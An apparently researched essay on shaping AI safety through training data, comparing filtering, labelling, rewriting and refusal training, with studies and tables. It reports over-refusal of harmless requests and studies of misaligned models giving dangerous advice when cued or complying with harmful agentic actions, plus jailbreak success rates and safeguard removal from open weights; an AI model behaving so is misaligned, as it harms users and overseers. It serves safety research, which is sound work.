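Much of the text that a hacking filter would target exists to help defenders. Companies use advisories to learn which versions of a program are unsafe, and published exploits to check whether their own systems are vulnerable and whether a fix works. They use malware analyses to learn what traces to look for after a break-in. Both Suryanto and colleagues and Yu and colleagues collected such material to train security assistants. Models also now write a lot of software, and a coding model that had never read this material might be more likely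 to reproduce the flaws it describes.

Moonshot makes a similar case for releasing the model's weights. According to AsiaOne, the company argues that open models let more organizations inspect their own code, including old systems that rarely get attention. Some of those organizations can't send confidential code to an outside company, so a model they can run privately is more useful to them than a better model run by someone else.

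Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends a good deal on how quickly people install fixes. The flaws in Moonshot's test had recently become public, which is a dangerous time for anyone who hasn't updated. Defenders can use a model to write a fix, but it protects people only once they install it, while an attacker can use an exploit as soon as it works. A large software company may update within hours, but a small hospital might take months, and it gains little from a model that finds flaws it has no staff to repair.

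For a hosted model, this is mostly an argument for keeping the security text. The developer can train the model on it, restrict who uses the skill, watch for misuse and change the safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model gives up most of that control on release because, as AISI notes, users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the model. Choices about training data therefore matter more for open models, even though the one published comparison suggests that late removal achieves little.

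Moonshot's standard for release compares the raw ability of its model with that of closed models, but most people can't use a closed model's full hacking ability because of its safeguards. An open model can therefore give attackers something new even when it is months behind. The standard also gets looser over time, since each advance in closed models allows a more capable open release. A fixed requirement, such as that the model fail to complete an attack on a network with basic defenses, wouldn't have this problem. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed such an attack in 3 of 10 tries, so it would not have met that requirement.

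## Must a model read harmful material in order to reject it?

An assistant has to recognize a harmful request before it can decline it, and a model that has read very little harmful text may be bad at this. If so, strictly filtering out weapons papers or hacking guides could make the finished assistant less safe, even though the purpose of filtering is to make it safer.

Jeff Wu, an AI researcher, made an early version of this argument about racism in *Filtering vs finetuning* (2021). Even if a developer removes every racist document from a corpus, the model may be able to write an essay defending a racist claim on request, because it has read plenty of essays and perhaps some similar claims. Wu preferred to keep the documents so that the model learns about racism in pretraining, and then fine-tune it to argue against racist claims. By analogy, parents who want an anti-racist child should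 teach the child about racism and how to combat it rather than hide it.

Wu expected filtering to work less well as models improve, because a better model can infer what a user wants from less evidence. So far the opposite has been true for medical knowledge, where Rathi and Radford found that filtering had more effect on larger models. Wu also expected fine-tuning to work better over time, because a better model needs fewer examples to learn what its developer wants.

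The argument holds only if reading harmful text makes a model better at recognizing it, and if better recognition makes the model easier to steer away from it.

### What toxicity filters cost in 2023

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) tested the claim about recognition by pretraining models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered versions of C4. The automatic tool Perspective scored each document from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which covers profanity, insults, threats and identity attacks. The researchers removed documents above a chosen score or, in one case, the least toxic documents. They then measured how much toxic text each model wrote and how well it identified toxic text after fine-tuning for that task. The table gives changes relative to a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

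| Documents removed from C4 | Text kept | Toxic output | Identifying toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| Scores below 0.06 (the least toxic) | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% |

Stricter filters reduced both abilities, and the model trained with the least toxic text removed was the best at identifying toxicity. Having less training text can't fully explain the reductions, because a quality filter that removed more than half of C4 raised identification by 1.8%.

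Even the strictest filter, though, lowered scores by only one or two points on two of the four identification tests. Scores fell further on the other two, from 89.0 to 82.1 and from 84.2 to 75.6. Those two contain hateful posts that people wrote to fool classifiers, so a model that has read little abuse may still recognize slurs but miss veiled insults.

### How a concept gets a direction

A model with a poor internal representation of harm could also be harder to steer. Each list of activations is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. Researchers have found that some concepts correspond to directions in this space. Moving the activations in the direction for toxicity makes the output more toxic, and moving them the opposite way makes it less so.

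A model has far more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap, and moving the activations along one also changes the concepts that overlap with it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, suspected that concepts that are rare in the training data overlap more with others. They define the entanglement of a feature (here, a concept that the model represents) as

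entanglement of feature i = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j,

where vᵢ and vⱼ are arrows of length 1 that point in the features' directions. The product vᵢ · vⱼ is the cosine of the angle between them, also called their cosine similarity. It is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular arrows and −1 for opposite ones. The definition ignores the sign because opposite directions interfere with each other too.

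In a crowded space, giving one feature a cleaner direction can leave the others more entangled. For example, three features in a flat plane each have an entanglement of 0.5 if their lines are evenly spaced at 60 degrees. If one line is instead vertical and the other two lie 10 degrees above and below the horizontal, the vertical feature's entanglement falls to 0.17, but that of the other two rises to 0.94.

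The Welch bound says how well all the features can do at once. With N features in M dimensions, the largest entanglement must be at least

√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)).

To see why, take every ordered pair of arrows, including each arrow paired with itself. Their squared cosines add up to at least N²/M. The N self-pairs contribute 1 each, so the other N(N − 1) pairs contribute at least N²/M − N. The average over those other pairs is therefore at least (N − M)/((N − 1)M), and the largest squared cosine can't be below the average. For three features in two dimensions, the largest cosine must be at least 0.5 in absolute value, so the even spacing above is the best possible.

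Li and colleagues tested their idea on a tiny model with four-dimensional activations (M = 4). It was trained on data from three artificial sources, each producing four distinct sequences of symbols, so there were 12 features (N = 12) and the bound is √(8/44), or about 0.43. The researchers made one source rarer than the others, varied how much data it supplied, and trained ten models on each mixture.

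When the rare source supplied little data, its features were more entangled than the rest. As its share grew, their entanglement dropped sharply and approached the average for the other features, about 0.8. But even the common features overlapped much more than the bound requires. An entanglement of 0.8 means an angle of 37 degrees to the nearest other feature, compared with about 65 degrees at the bound.

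Meaningless symbols are very different from toxic text, but there is related evidence from real models. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that the more often pairs such as France and Paris occur together in pretraining, the more likely a model is to represent the relation between a country and its capital in a simple linear way. This is a correlation, and it concerns facts rather than harm. It could also support filtering, because a developer who wants a model to know nothing about nerve agents would want it to represent them poorly.

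### Training on 4chan

Li and colleagues then ran the experiment with a real but small language model, Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They pretrained versions of it on C4 plus posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. They kept the amount of C4 constant and varied 4chan's share of the total from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained two models on each corpus, and the corpora ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

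Base models trained on more 4chan data generally wrote more toxic text. They also represented toxicity more clearly. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activations in each part of a model. The classifiers for the model trained on 25% 4chan data were about one percentage point more accurate on average than those for the model trained without it, and more of them were highly accurate.

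The researchers steered each model by picking the 30 parts where toxicity was easiest to detect and shifting their activations away from it while the model wrote. After steering, the model whose training data was 10% 4chan was the least toxic. Models trained on a higher share of 4chan were more toxic than that, but still less toxic than the steered model trained on C4 alone.

The table compares these two models on two sets of prompts. Toxigen contains statements about minority groups, and Real Toxicity Prompts contains openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100. The last column gives the model's average −log p penalty on ordinary web text, which shows how much steering damages its general ability.

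| Training text | Steering | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
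| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

The score of 2.63 is impressive, but the steering needed to reach it makes the model worse at predicting text. A penalty of 2.62 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 7.3%, and a penalty of 3.23 means about 4.0%. It's fairer to compare models with similar damage. On Toxigen, the 4chan model is still clearly better, because weak steering makes it less toxic than strong steering makes the C4 model, with much less damage. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the advantage nearly disappears. The 4chan model scores 14.28 at a penalty of 2.85, and the C4 model scores 13.33 at 2.88.

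A simpler test may be better evidence that the 4chan model had a clearer concept of toxicity. The researchers just told the models to be respectful and avoid toxic content. This cut the 4chan model's score on Real Toxicity Prompts from 46.08 to 24.84 without reducing its general ability, but barely changed the C4 model's score (31.15 to 31.00). Perhaps the C4 model's concept of toxicity was too vague for the instruction to work.

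More conventional post-training also worked better on models trained on some 4chan data. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to favor the better of two answers. After DPO, the Toxigen score was 38.86 with no 4chan data, 27.45 with 10%, 26.88 with 15% and 29.34 with 20%. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers showed the same pattern, but the benefit was very small, with a score of 39.27 with no 4chan data and 37.62 with 10%.

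The researchers also attacked the models with automatically generated strings of text designed to make them comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack worked on at least 80% of requests for both models. With strong steering, it worked on 46% of 200 requests for the C4 model and 38.5% for the 4chan model, a difference of 15 requests that could be due to chance.

### How much exposure is enough?

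Li and colleagues warn that the best proportion will differ between models, so developers shouldn't treat 10% as a general rule. That figure is about 200 times the estimated share of extremist and hateful documents in Dolma. Mendu and colleagues found such material in C4 too, so the experiment compares a lot of exposure with a little, rather than with none.

The number of tokens may matter more than the percentage. The best model was trained on roughly 2.2 billion tokens of 4chan, which would be only about 0.01% of Reflection's pretraining text. If so, an ordinary web corpus probably contains enough hateful text for a model to form the concept, even after filtering removes most of it. The findings would then be a reason to accept imperfect filtering, but not to add more hateful text. Still, a developer could filter too much. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*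 (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), the least safe base models were those trained only on safe text.

Recognizing harm and producing it also seem to rely on partly different parameters. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that deleting selected parameters from trained models sharply reduced their ability to write harmful responses, but they could still largely detect harmful requests, explain what was wrong with them and refuse them. So a model doesn't have to be good at writing propaganda to recognize it. But these models had already learned to do both, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn to recognize harmful text without reading any.

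### Refusing what is unfamiliar

Rathi and Radford found a case where removing text made refusal easier to teach. They trained their largest models to chat, then fine-tuned each one to refuse common health questions and answer general requests. They tested each model on new examples of both, and repeated the fine-tuning three times.

The model trained with medical tokens replaced by a placeholder refused health questions at twice the rate of the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more general requests. The model trained with loss masking, which still read the medical tokens, refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The model trained with whole medical documents removed refused general requests almost as often as health questions, so it hadn't learned what it was supposed to refuse. It did somewhat better when the researchers taught it to produce a single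 refusal token instead of a sentence.

Rathi and Radford argue that this is consistent with the 4chan results, despite the apparent contradiction. A model that has never seen medical tokens can learn to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. Toxic text looks more familiar, because threats and insults consist mostly of words that a model has read in harmless sentences. To recognize a threat, the model has to understand what the words mean together.

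The researchers tested this account by training simple classifiers on the models' activations. The classifiers separated medical tokens from others almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, and the gap shrank as the models grew. But they were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease in small models trained with token filtering than in unfiltered ones. This is what we'd expect if the small filtered models mostly represented medical text as unfamiliar, with little distinction between fields.

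The account doesn't fully explain why document filtering failed. The document-filtered model was trained on more medical text than the model trained with placeholders and less than the unfiltered one, yet it generalized worse than either. It may have had enough medical text to make medicine familiar, but not enough to understand it. If so, a filter that misses some text could be worse for refusal training than a thorough filter or none, but one experiment on one subject isn't enough to establish that.

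Refusing questions because they are unfamiliar would also be a crude safeguard for conflict topics. If a developer removed every token related to sarin and then trained the model to refuse questions about it, the model would probably refuse a historian who asked about the 1995 Tokyo subway attack as readily as someone who asked how to make sarin. It might also fail to refuse a request for instructions to build a simple bomb if it was worded in everyday language.

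### Knowledge and propensity

*Deep Ignorance* proposes a way to reconcile these findings. Propensities such as toxic language or a willingness to comply with harmful requests don't require precise knowledge, so a model may need to understand harmful behavior to avoid them. But when a harmful task does require precise technical knowledge, removing the few documents that contain it leaves the model unable to help. EleutherAI's account of the study gives the example of a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb, which is unlikely to be much help even if it never refuses.

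The researchers call this speculation, but they have some evidence for the part about propensities. They attacked filtered models from the *Safety Pretraining* project, which had removed harmful text in general rather than text on one scientific subject. These models didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

Other results fit less well. Rathi and Radford improved refusal, which is a propensity, by removing text, at least for a whole subject. Tice and colleagues reduced another propensity, choosing misaligned actions, by removing most text about AI, though adding examples of an AI behaving well helped much more. They suggest that the filtered model simply didn't know what was at stake in such choices. But the added examples showed good behavior, so the improvement from adding them doesn't show that a model has to read about bad behavior.

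The benefit of exposure also depends on what happens after pretraining. Longpre and colleagues' strictest filter roughly halved toxic output in models without safety training, and Li and colleagues' best model was more toxic than the C4 model until it was steered. A company that runs its own model can always apply the steering, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave it out.

The studies differ in method as well as subject. Li and colleagues added text and measured what the models wrote after steering. *Deep Ignorance* removed text and measured answers to biology questions, but it didn't train its models to follow instructions, so it couldn't test whether they would refuse. A fair test would remove hateful text and a body of technical text, in different combinations, from the training data of one set of models, then measure knowledge, recognition and refusal in all of them.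 Hacking would need a separate test because models can learn it by practice and it doesn't fit well into either category.

### A bomb manual, a war memoir and a manifesto

A bomb manual is the easiest kind of harmful material to justify removing from training data. Its danger lies in exact quantities and steps, which a model doesn't need in order to recognize a request for a bomb. It can learn what bombs do and why people ask about them from news reports and court rulings. But the case for removal assumes that the knowledge is rare, which isn't true of the simplest devices. An assistant may also find the manual on the web, and safety then depends on whether it recognizes the request and declines. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model that has never read such a manual is worse at recognizing and declining these requests.

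If this explanation is right, a developer should keep most war memoirs. A soldier's account of an ambush usually contains little precise technical knowledge, and it may teach a model a lot about what violence does to people. If a former resistance fighter describes how to build a booby trap, the developer could remove those sentences and keep the rest. A toxicity filter might well delete the whole book for its swearing. When Longpre and colleagues compared the sources in the Pile, another large corpus, books had the highest toxicity and some of the highest-quality text. The distinction between knowledge and propensity doesn't address whether a memoir's account of the war is fair, which is a question of viewpoint.

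A manifesto is the hardest of the three cases. Removing it from the training data withholds little that an attacker needs to know. Extremists often use coded phrases, and a model trained without them might answer a believer politely without recognizing what the phrases mean. A model may therefore need to learn how manifestos argue, but it could do so from court rulings and histories that quote the phrases and explain them. Li and colleagues compared models trained on different amounts of raw 4chan data, so their experiment can't show whether text about 4chan would have worked as well. A direct test would replace the posts with the same number of tokens of reporting and research that quote them, then check whether the model is as easy to steer.

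## Can labelling or rewriting do better than removal?

A developer who deletes the Gunpowder Plot manifesto loses a source that historians need, and the model gets one fewer example of how writers of such texts argue. Labelling and rewriting can keep some or all of the content while changing what the model learns from it. The table shows what a model might read in place of the invented line "Gunpowder is the answer this tyrant king has earned, and whoever lights it is a hero."

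| Method | What the model would read |
|---|---|
| Label at the start | A marker meaning "bad", then the line unchanged |
| Tags throughout | The line unchanged, with a marker meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random points inside it |
| Rewriting with context | "The plotters called King James a tyrant and said that whoever blew him up would be a hero. Such praise is dangerous, because it can persuade others to kill." |
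| Request and refusal | Someone asks for a leaflet praising whoever lights the gunpowder. An assistant declines, explains that it would encourage murder, and offers to explain why English Catholics were angry. |

Both kinds of label keep every word of the manifesto. The rewritten version keeps the manifesto's main claim but attributes it to the plotters, as a history book would, while the refusal keeps little more than the topic.

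### Marking good and bad text

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak et al., 2023) describes an early form of labelling called conditional training. A program scores each sentence or line of the corpus and puts a "good" marker in front of it if it reaches a chosen score, or a "bad" marker if it doesn't. The model trains on all of this text in the usual way, so it learns how text continues after each marker. To get good text from the finished model, the developer starts its output with a "good" marker.

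On an anonymous forum post that calls attackers heroes, a marker could supply the context that the text itself lacks.

Labelling, like filtering, needs a classifier and a threshold chosen by the developer. Mistakes do less damage with labelling, because a news report wrongly labelled as harmful stays in the corpus and the model can still learn its facts. But the model may also learn to avoid writing like that report.

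Maini and colleagues note that conditional training led to less toxic output than fine-tuning in models with around 100 million parameters. Conditional training also somewhat reduced the models' general ability. Korbak and colleagues suspect this was because the text they used to measure ability had no markers, and they think leaving some training sentences unmarked probably helps. Introducing the markers after pretraining was harder, and made both the model's behavior and its general ability noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens.

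### Turning web pages into lessons and refusals

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues combined tags, rewriting and refusals. They first scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe) in two ways. They trained a small classifier on a sample of pages scored by GPT-4o-mini, and they prompted a 7-billion-parameter model to apply the same scale. Each page got the higher of the two scores, because the researchers preferred false alarms to missed harm.

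The scale measures whether a text is suitable for a general audience, including children. Unlike the European regulation, it has no exemption for journalism or history. A brief mention of weapons or crime scores 3, detailed references to illegal activities score 4, and instructions for harmful acts score 5. The news report of Fawkes's arrest would probably score 3, and the manual 5. The scale's worked example, a sentence saying that "we should overthrow the government" because it is corrupt, scores 4, and Paine's *Common Sense* might well score 4 too.

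Pages that scored 0 stayed as they were. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3 as lessons for middle-school students, in formats that included podcasts, textbook chapters and conversations between a parent and a child. The prompts required the model to keep all the main ideas, explain why some of them are sensitive, and make every sentence safe even out of context. The rewriting produced more than 100 billion tokens.

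This kind of rewriting may not preserve many facts. One published example starts from the caption of a postcard showing the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The caption also mentions that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks about an old picture of people hanging from trees, and a parent explains that lynchings are often connected to racism. The part of the conversation that Maini and colleagues print leaves out the city, the year and the trade in souvenirs, and it adds the trees, which the caption doesn't mention. A model could learn an attitude to lynching from this text, but it could learn very little about the history.

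A model turned each page that scored 4 or 5 into a dialogue in which someone asks for something harmful that the page contained, and an assistant politely declines, gives a reason and may suggest an alternative. The researchers varied the speakers' names and occupations to make the dialogues more diverse. They then used Llama 3.1 to turn the dialogues into short moral education articles.

If this method turns an account of revolution such as *Common Sense* into a refusal, it teaches the model that a call for American independence is something to decline, whereas deleting the text only leaves a gap. The rewriting model also adds moral commentary to 100 billion tokens of text, so the views in that commentary about which uprisings were justified could have more influence than those of any single website.

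### Tags as a harm detector

Maini and colleagues also inserted a special tag meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random positions within unsafe passages. The number of tags was 5% of the passage's length in tokens, so a passage of 1,000 tokens got about 50. Safe text never contained the tag. A rate of 5% gave better results than 3% or 10%.

The model learns to predict the tag like any other token. Since the tag follows about one token in 20 in unsafe text and none in safe text, an ideal model would give it a probability of roughly

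p(tag comes next) ≈ 0.05 × p(the passage is unsafe).

The developer can therefore read the model's own estimate of harm at every step, without a separate classifier.

SafeBeam uses this in decoding, the process of choosing tokens from a model's probabilities. It keeps several partial answers at once and extends each with several likely next tokens. It then calculates how probable the tag would be after each extended answer and discards the half where the tag is most probable. From the rest, it keeps the answers that are most probable under the model and repeats the process. If a prompt ended "whoever lights the gunpowder is", the continuation "a hero" should make the tag more probable than "a traitor" would, so SafeBeam would tend to drop "a hero".

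SafeBeam only ranks the candidates against each other. It keeps half of them and discards the rest, regardless of how many are harmful.

### What the fall from 38.8% to 8.4% means

Maini and colleagues report that their methods cut attack success, the share of harmful requests that a model complied with, from 38.8% to 8.4%. The requests came from four standard safety tests, and the models had 1.7 billion parameters. Both figures apply only after three stages of training: pretraining, training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and further training on school mathematics problems. The last stage is included because further training often weakens a model's refusals, even when it is unrelated to safety. The table gives the results at each stage, taken from a chart in which the final figure is 8.3%.

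| Stage | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After instruction and refusal training | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After mathematics training | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

Right after refusal training, all the models did well, so a developer who tested them only then would see little benefit from changing the corpus. The difference between them reappeared once the mathematics training had weakened the refusals. The method is therefore most relevant to models that customers will adapt.

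The mathematics training wasn't meant to make the model harmful, so these results don't show how well the methods would withstand adversarial fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* ran that test on filtered models from the same project and found no consistent benefit.

Maini and colleagues also added the changes one at a time and measured attack success after the mathematics training.

| Training text | Attack success | Change from the row above |
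|---|---|---|
| All the original pages | 38.8% | |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 points |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Plus moral education | 23.0% | −2.1 |
| Plus tags and SafeBeam | 8.3% | −14.7 |

Removing every page that scored above 0 made the model slightly less safe, and adding rewritten pages more than reversed this. Maini and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that moral education brought the largest gain. The rate after moral education is 20.0% in their text but 23.0% in their chart. Even at 20.0%, the gain would be 5.1 points, well below the gain from rewriting or refusals.

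About half the total improvement came with tags and SafeBeam. Some of that could come from the switch in decoding, because the other models used ordinary sampling. A fairer comparison would include the same search without the tag. When the researchers introduced the tag only after pretraining, attack success was about 30%. That suggests early exposure to the tag matters, but this model also lacked the rewritten pages and refusals.

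Like the 4chan experiment, the comparison with removal is evidence against training a model only on harmless text, but it provides little evidence against narrow filters. Keeping only pages that score 0 removes mild swearing, brief mentions of politics and nearly all reporting of violence. A filter that deleted only weapons manuals would keep most of that material.

### When to introduce the changes

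Sam and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Maini's, tested whether it helps to train models on safe text before introducing subjects such as massacres. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They introduced the rewritten pages, refusals and tags at the start, after 20% or 60% of the tokens, or never. Before that point, the models saw only safe text. The table shows which schedule produced the safest model.

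| Test | Ordinary decoding | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction and refusal training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics training | 20% | 0% |
| Attacks with automatically generated text strings | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary decoding, the base model that never received the safety data was the least safe. SafeBeam generally worked best when the tags were present from the start, presumably because the model had more practice predicting them. Simple classifiers also separated safe from unsafe text more accurately when they used the activations of models that started on the safety data early, especially with tags. A later start worked better only in the test with automatically generated attack strings.

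The experiment can't fully separate timing from quantity. A model that starts the safety mixture at 0% of training trains on it for all 600 billion tokens, one that starts at 20% for 480 billion, and one that starts at 60% for 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that quantity alone can't explain the results, because more safety data didn't always make a model safer. Their argument assumes that more safety data is always better. If the best amount were less than 600 billion tokens, the same pattern could appear even if timing made no difference. Giving every model the same amount of safety data at different times would separate the two effects.

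Starting early did make the models slightly better on general tests, averaging 37.2% with a start at 0% and 36.1% with safe text only. The largest difference was on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, where the scores were 12.7% and 6.0%. In Maini and colleagues' own comparison, however, adding rewritten pages to the safe text lowered the TriviaQA score from 34.6% to 33.0%. The first result seems to support the idea that rewriting saves facts that deletion would lose, but the two studies together don't establish this, and neither tested knowledge of the history of wars or attacks.

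SafeBeam may also make a model refuse more than it should. In Sam and colleagues' tests on harmless requests, models that had started early refused slightly more often with SafeBeam, though the answers they gave were more often helpful.

### Do models heed a warning?

These experiments measured whether models comply with harmful requests. They didn't test whether a model absorbs a claim described as false in its training text, which matters more for propaganda.

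Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents that supported 24 invented facts, ranging from the plausible (a golfer's decision about joining a new league) to the absurd (gravity follows an inverse cube law). For each fact, they trained a model on 40,000 of these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages, then asked it questions to see whether it would use the invented fact or the true one.

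In one variation, every document opened with a statement that it was synthetic and meant to make models "believe something false". In another, the opening also identified which parts were false. Both warnings reduced belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on belief in the plausible ones. The model could interpret the warnings, since it answered that the documents were false when the researchers asked whether they were trustworthy.

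The apparent authority of the source made little difference either. Removing every named expert and institution from the documents barely changed how well the model absorbed the claims. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that models learn to trust reliable-looking sources more, but found no strong sign of this effect here.

Warnings did work when Slocum and colleagues wrote the false claims as chat conversations, each with an instruction that the facts were false but that the model must pretend they were true. After training, the model didn't treat the claims as true when the instruction was absent. The researchers suggest that the model learned the claims as part of a role. The same approach was only partly effective in ordinary documents, which make up most of a pretraining corpus.

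This is discouraging for accounts of conflict, because effective propaganda is usually plausible. Putting "this is state propaganda" at the top of an article might do little to stop a model from absorbing its version of events. But the experiment repeated one claim thousands of times during brief fine-tuning, with almost nothing to contradict it, whereas in pretraining a model would also read other accounts of the same war. The experiment's warnings were also about truth, while a label such as "this text glorifies murder" is about approval. No experiment appears to have tested such labels on real manifestos.

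### Labels that leak

A label might still control when a model behaves badly, even if it doesn't stop the model from absorbing facts. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to teach a model such a label before post-training. They added a new "quarantine" token to a 120-billion-parameter base model and midtrained it on ordinary text and 300 million tokens of documents about the token. The documents described AI systems that misbehave in quarantine mode, for the sake of research, and behave well everywhere else.

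The researchers then fine-tuned the model to give dangerous financial, medical and sports advice, using the token in the prompt to tell the model it was in quarantine mode. They then tested it without the token. The table shows how often it gave dangerous advice and how often it misbehaved on six broader tests.

| Model and test prompt | Dangerous advice | Broader misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| No midtraining on the token, ordinary prompt | 49% | 41% |
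| Midtraining on the token, ordinary prompt | 21% | 17% |
| The same model, "sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| The same model, "simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| The same model, "quarantine mode" in ordinary words | 51% | 37% |

The label more than halved the bad behavior under an ordinary prompt, but words similar in meaning to the label brought much or all of it back. The method also failed in a smaller model, gave mixed results in a larger one, and worked less well with 1.8 billion tokens of documents than with 300 million. Part of the benefit didn't depend on what the label meant, since documents about an AI that talks only about baking in quarantine mode also helped somewhat.

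O'Brien and colleagues found that inoculation prompting, which puts an explicit request for the bad behavior into the fine-tuning examples, worked at least as well overall and needed no midtraining. But *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that after this method too, prompts that resembled the request could bring the behavior back, even when they said the opposite.

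Another of their experiments is the closest parallel to an educational label. Earlier research fine-tuned models on insecure code that users had explicitly requested for educational purposes, and found no broader misbehavior. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the tests with prompts that mentioned an educational purpose, GPT-4.1 misbehaved significantly, so the educational frame in the training data had become a cue for bad behavior.

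Mixing in good examples hid the problem in a similar way. GPT-4o, fine-tuned on a mixture with 20% insecure code, gave harmful answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions. The rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked for answers in a format that resembled the code.

Fine-tuning an assistant on bad behavior is different from pretraining a model on a labelled manifesto, but the results suggest that ordinary questions aren't enough to test a model trained on labelled text. Developers should also use prompts that imitate the labels, the commentary around them and the documents themselves.

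### A labelled manual still teaches the method

The strongest objection to labelling is that the model still learns whatever the text contains. If a bomb manual has a tag after every twentieth token, training still rewards the model for predicting the next step in the instructions, and the tag doesn't make those steps less accurate. Someone who wants the instructions could try to get around the label, or fine-tune the model until the label has no effect.

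With an open-weight model, this may take very little effort. SafeBeam is a decoding method, so a user can switch to another one. In Maini and colleagues' test after the mathematics training, returning to ordinary decoding raised attack success from 8.3% to 23.0% without retraining. With conditional training, a user could start the output with the bad marker. A company that hosts its own model can prevent both because it controls the decoding and can block the markers.

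Rewriting does better against this objection, but only to the extent that it deletes harmful content. If the rewritten manual leaves out the quantities and steps, the model can't learn them from that page. It might still learn them from other pages, as it might after filtering, and an attacker could supply them in a prompt. If the rewritten manual keeps the steps and adds a warning, the model learns both. Maini and colleagues instruct the rewriting model to keep all the main ideas and to remove harmful content, but it can't do both for a manual.

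None of these studies measured how much dangerous knowledge their models retained, so it's unclear how often the rewriting left usable instructions in place. Experts could check this by reading the rewritten pages before any training and judging what an attacker could still learn from them.

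## How does filtering compare with training a model to refuse?

Refusal training doesn't change the pretraining corpus. The model still learns what it can from a bomb manual during pretraining, and the developer then trains it to refuse requests for the contents. This costs much less than pretraining a model on a filtered corpus, and the developer can change the policy later without repeating pretraining. How well refusal training works depends on who is asking and whether they can change the model.

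### How a model learns to refuse

Reflection describes the process in detail for its open-weight model, Beam. The company trained a separate copy of the model for safety and later merged it with a copy trained for coding and similar work.

The safety copy first learned from example answers. A model received a request together with Reflection's safety policy and wrote several candidate answers, each with its reasoning. A judge model removed answers that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Another model then rewrote the reasoning in the remaining answers so that it no longer recited the policy. The safety copy trained on the results without seeing the policy, so it had to learn to apply the principles without being given them. Safety examples made up only 1.6% of the data at this stage.

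The next stage was reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests or "pivoting" (helping with a different goal, such as prevention). On harmless requests, it rewarded only answering. The mixture contained five harmful requests for every harmless one, which may have made the model refuse too much. During this stage, the model's success rate on harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, but its rate of answering harmless ones fell by 10.5%. Merging the two copies then undid roughly half of the gain on harmful requests and most of the loss on harmless ones.

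Reflection then tested Beam and other open-weight models on 1,500 human-written conversations, about half of them adversarial. The table shows how often six of the models refused or pivoted on harmful requests in three categories, and how often they refused ordinary requests from a large sample of real chats.

| Model | Cyberattacks | Violence and terrorism | Biological weapons | Ordinary chats refused |
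|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 88.9% | 88.8% | 83.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.2% | 82.0% | 78.1% | 4.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 79.6% | 75.9% | 61.1% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.4% | 69.6% | 59.9% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 67.0% | 72.6% | 63.0% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 36.9% | 35.6% | 24.4% | 2.0% |

The test counts any attempt at an answer as a failure, even one that leaves out the dangerous details, so the real rates of harmful help are probably lower than these figures. But the differences between models are large. Beam and DeepSeek V4 Flash refused ordinary chats about equally often, so a developer can evidently train much firmer refusals without making a model noticeably worse for ordinary conversation.

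A model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may still comply when acting as an agent. Beam refused more often than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in conversation, but when a simulated user pressed tool-using models over many turns to carry out harmful actions, Beam complied in 14.5% of cases and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 4.4%. The test did not cover cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction.

### Why refusals are easy to lose

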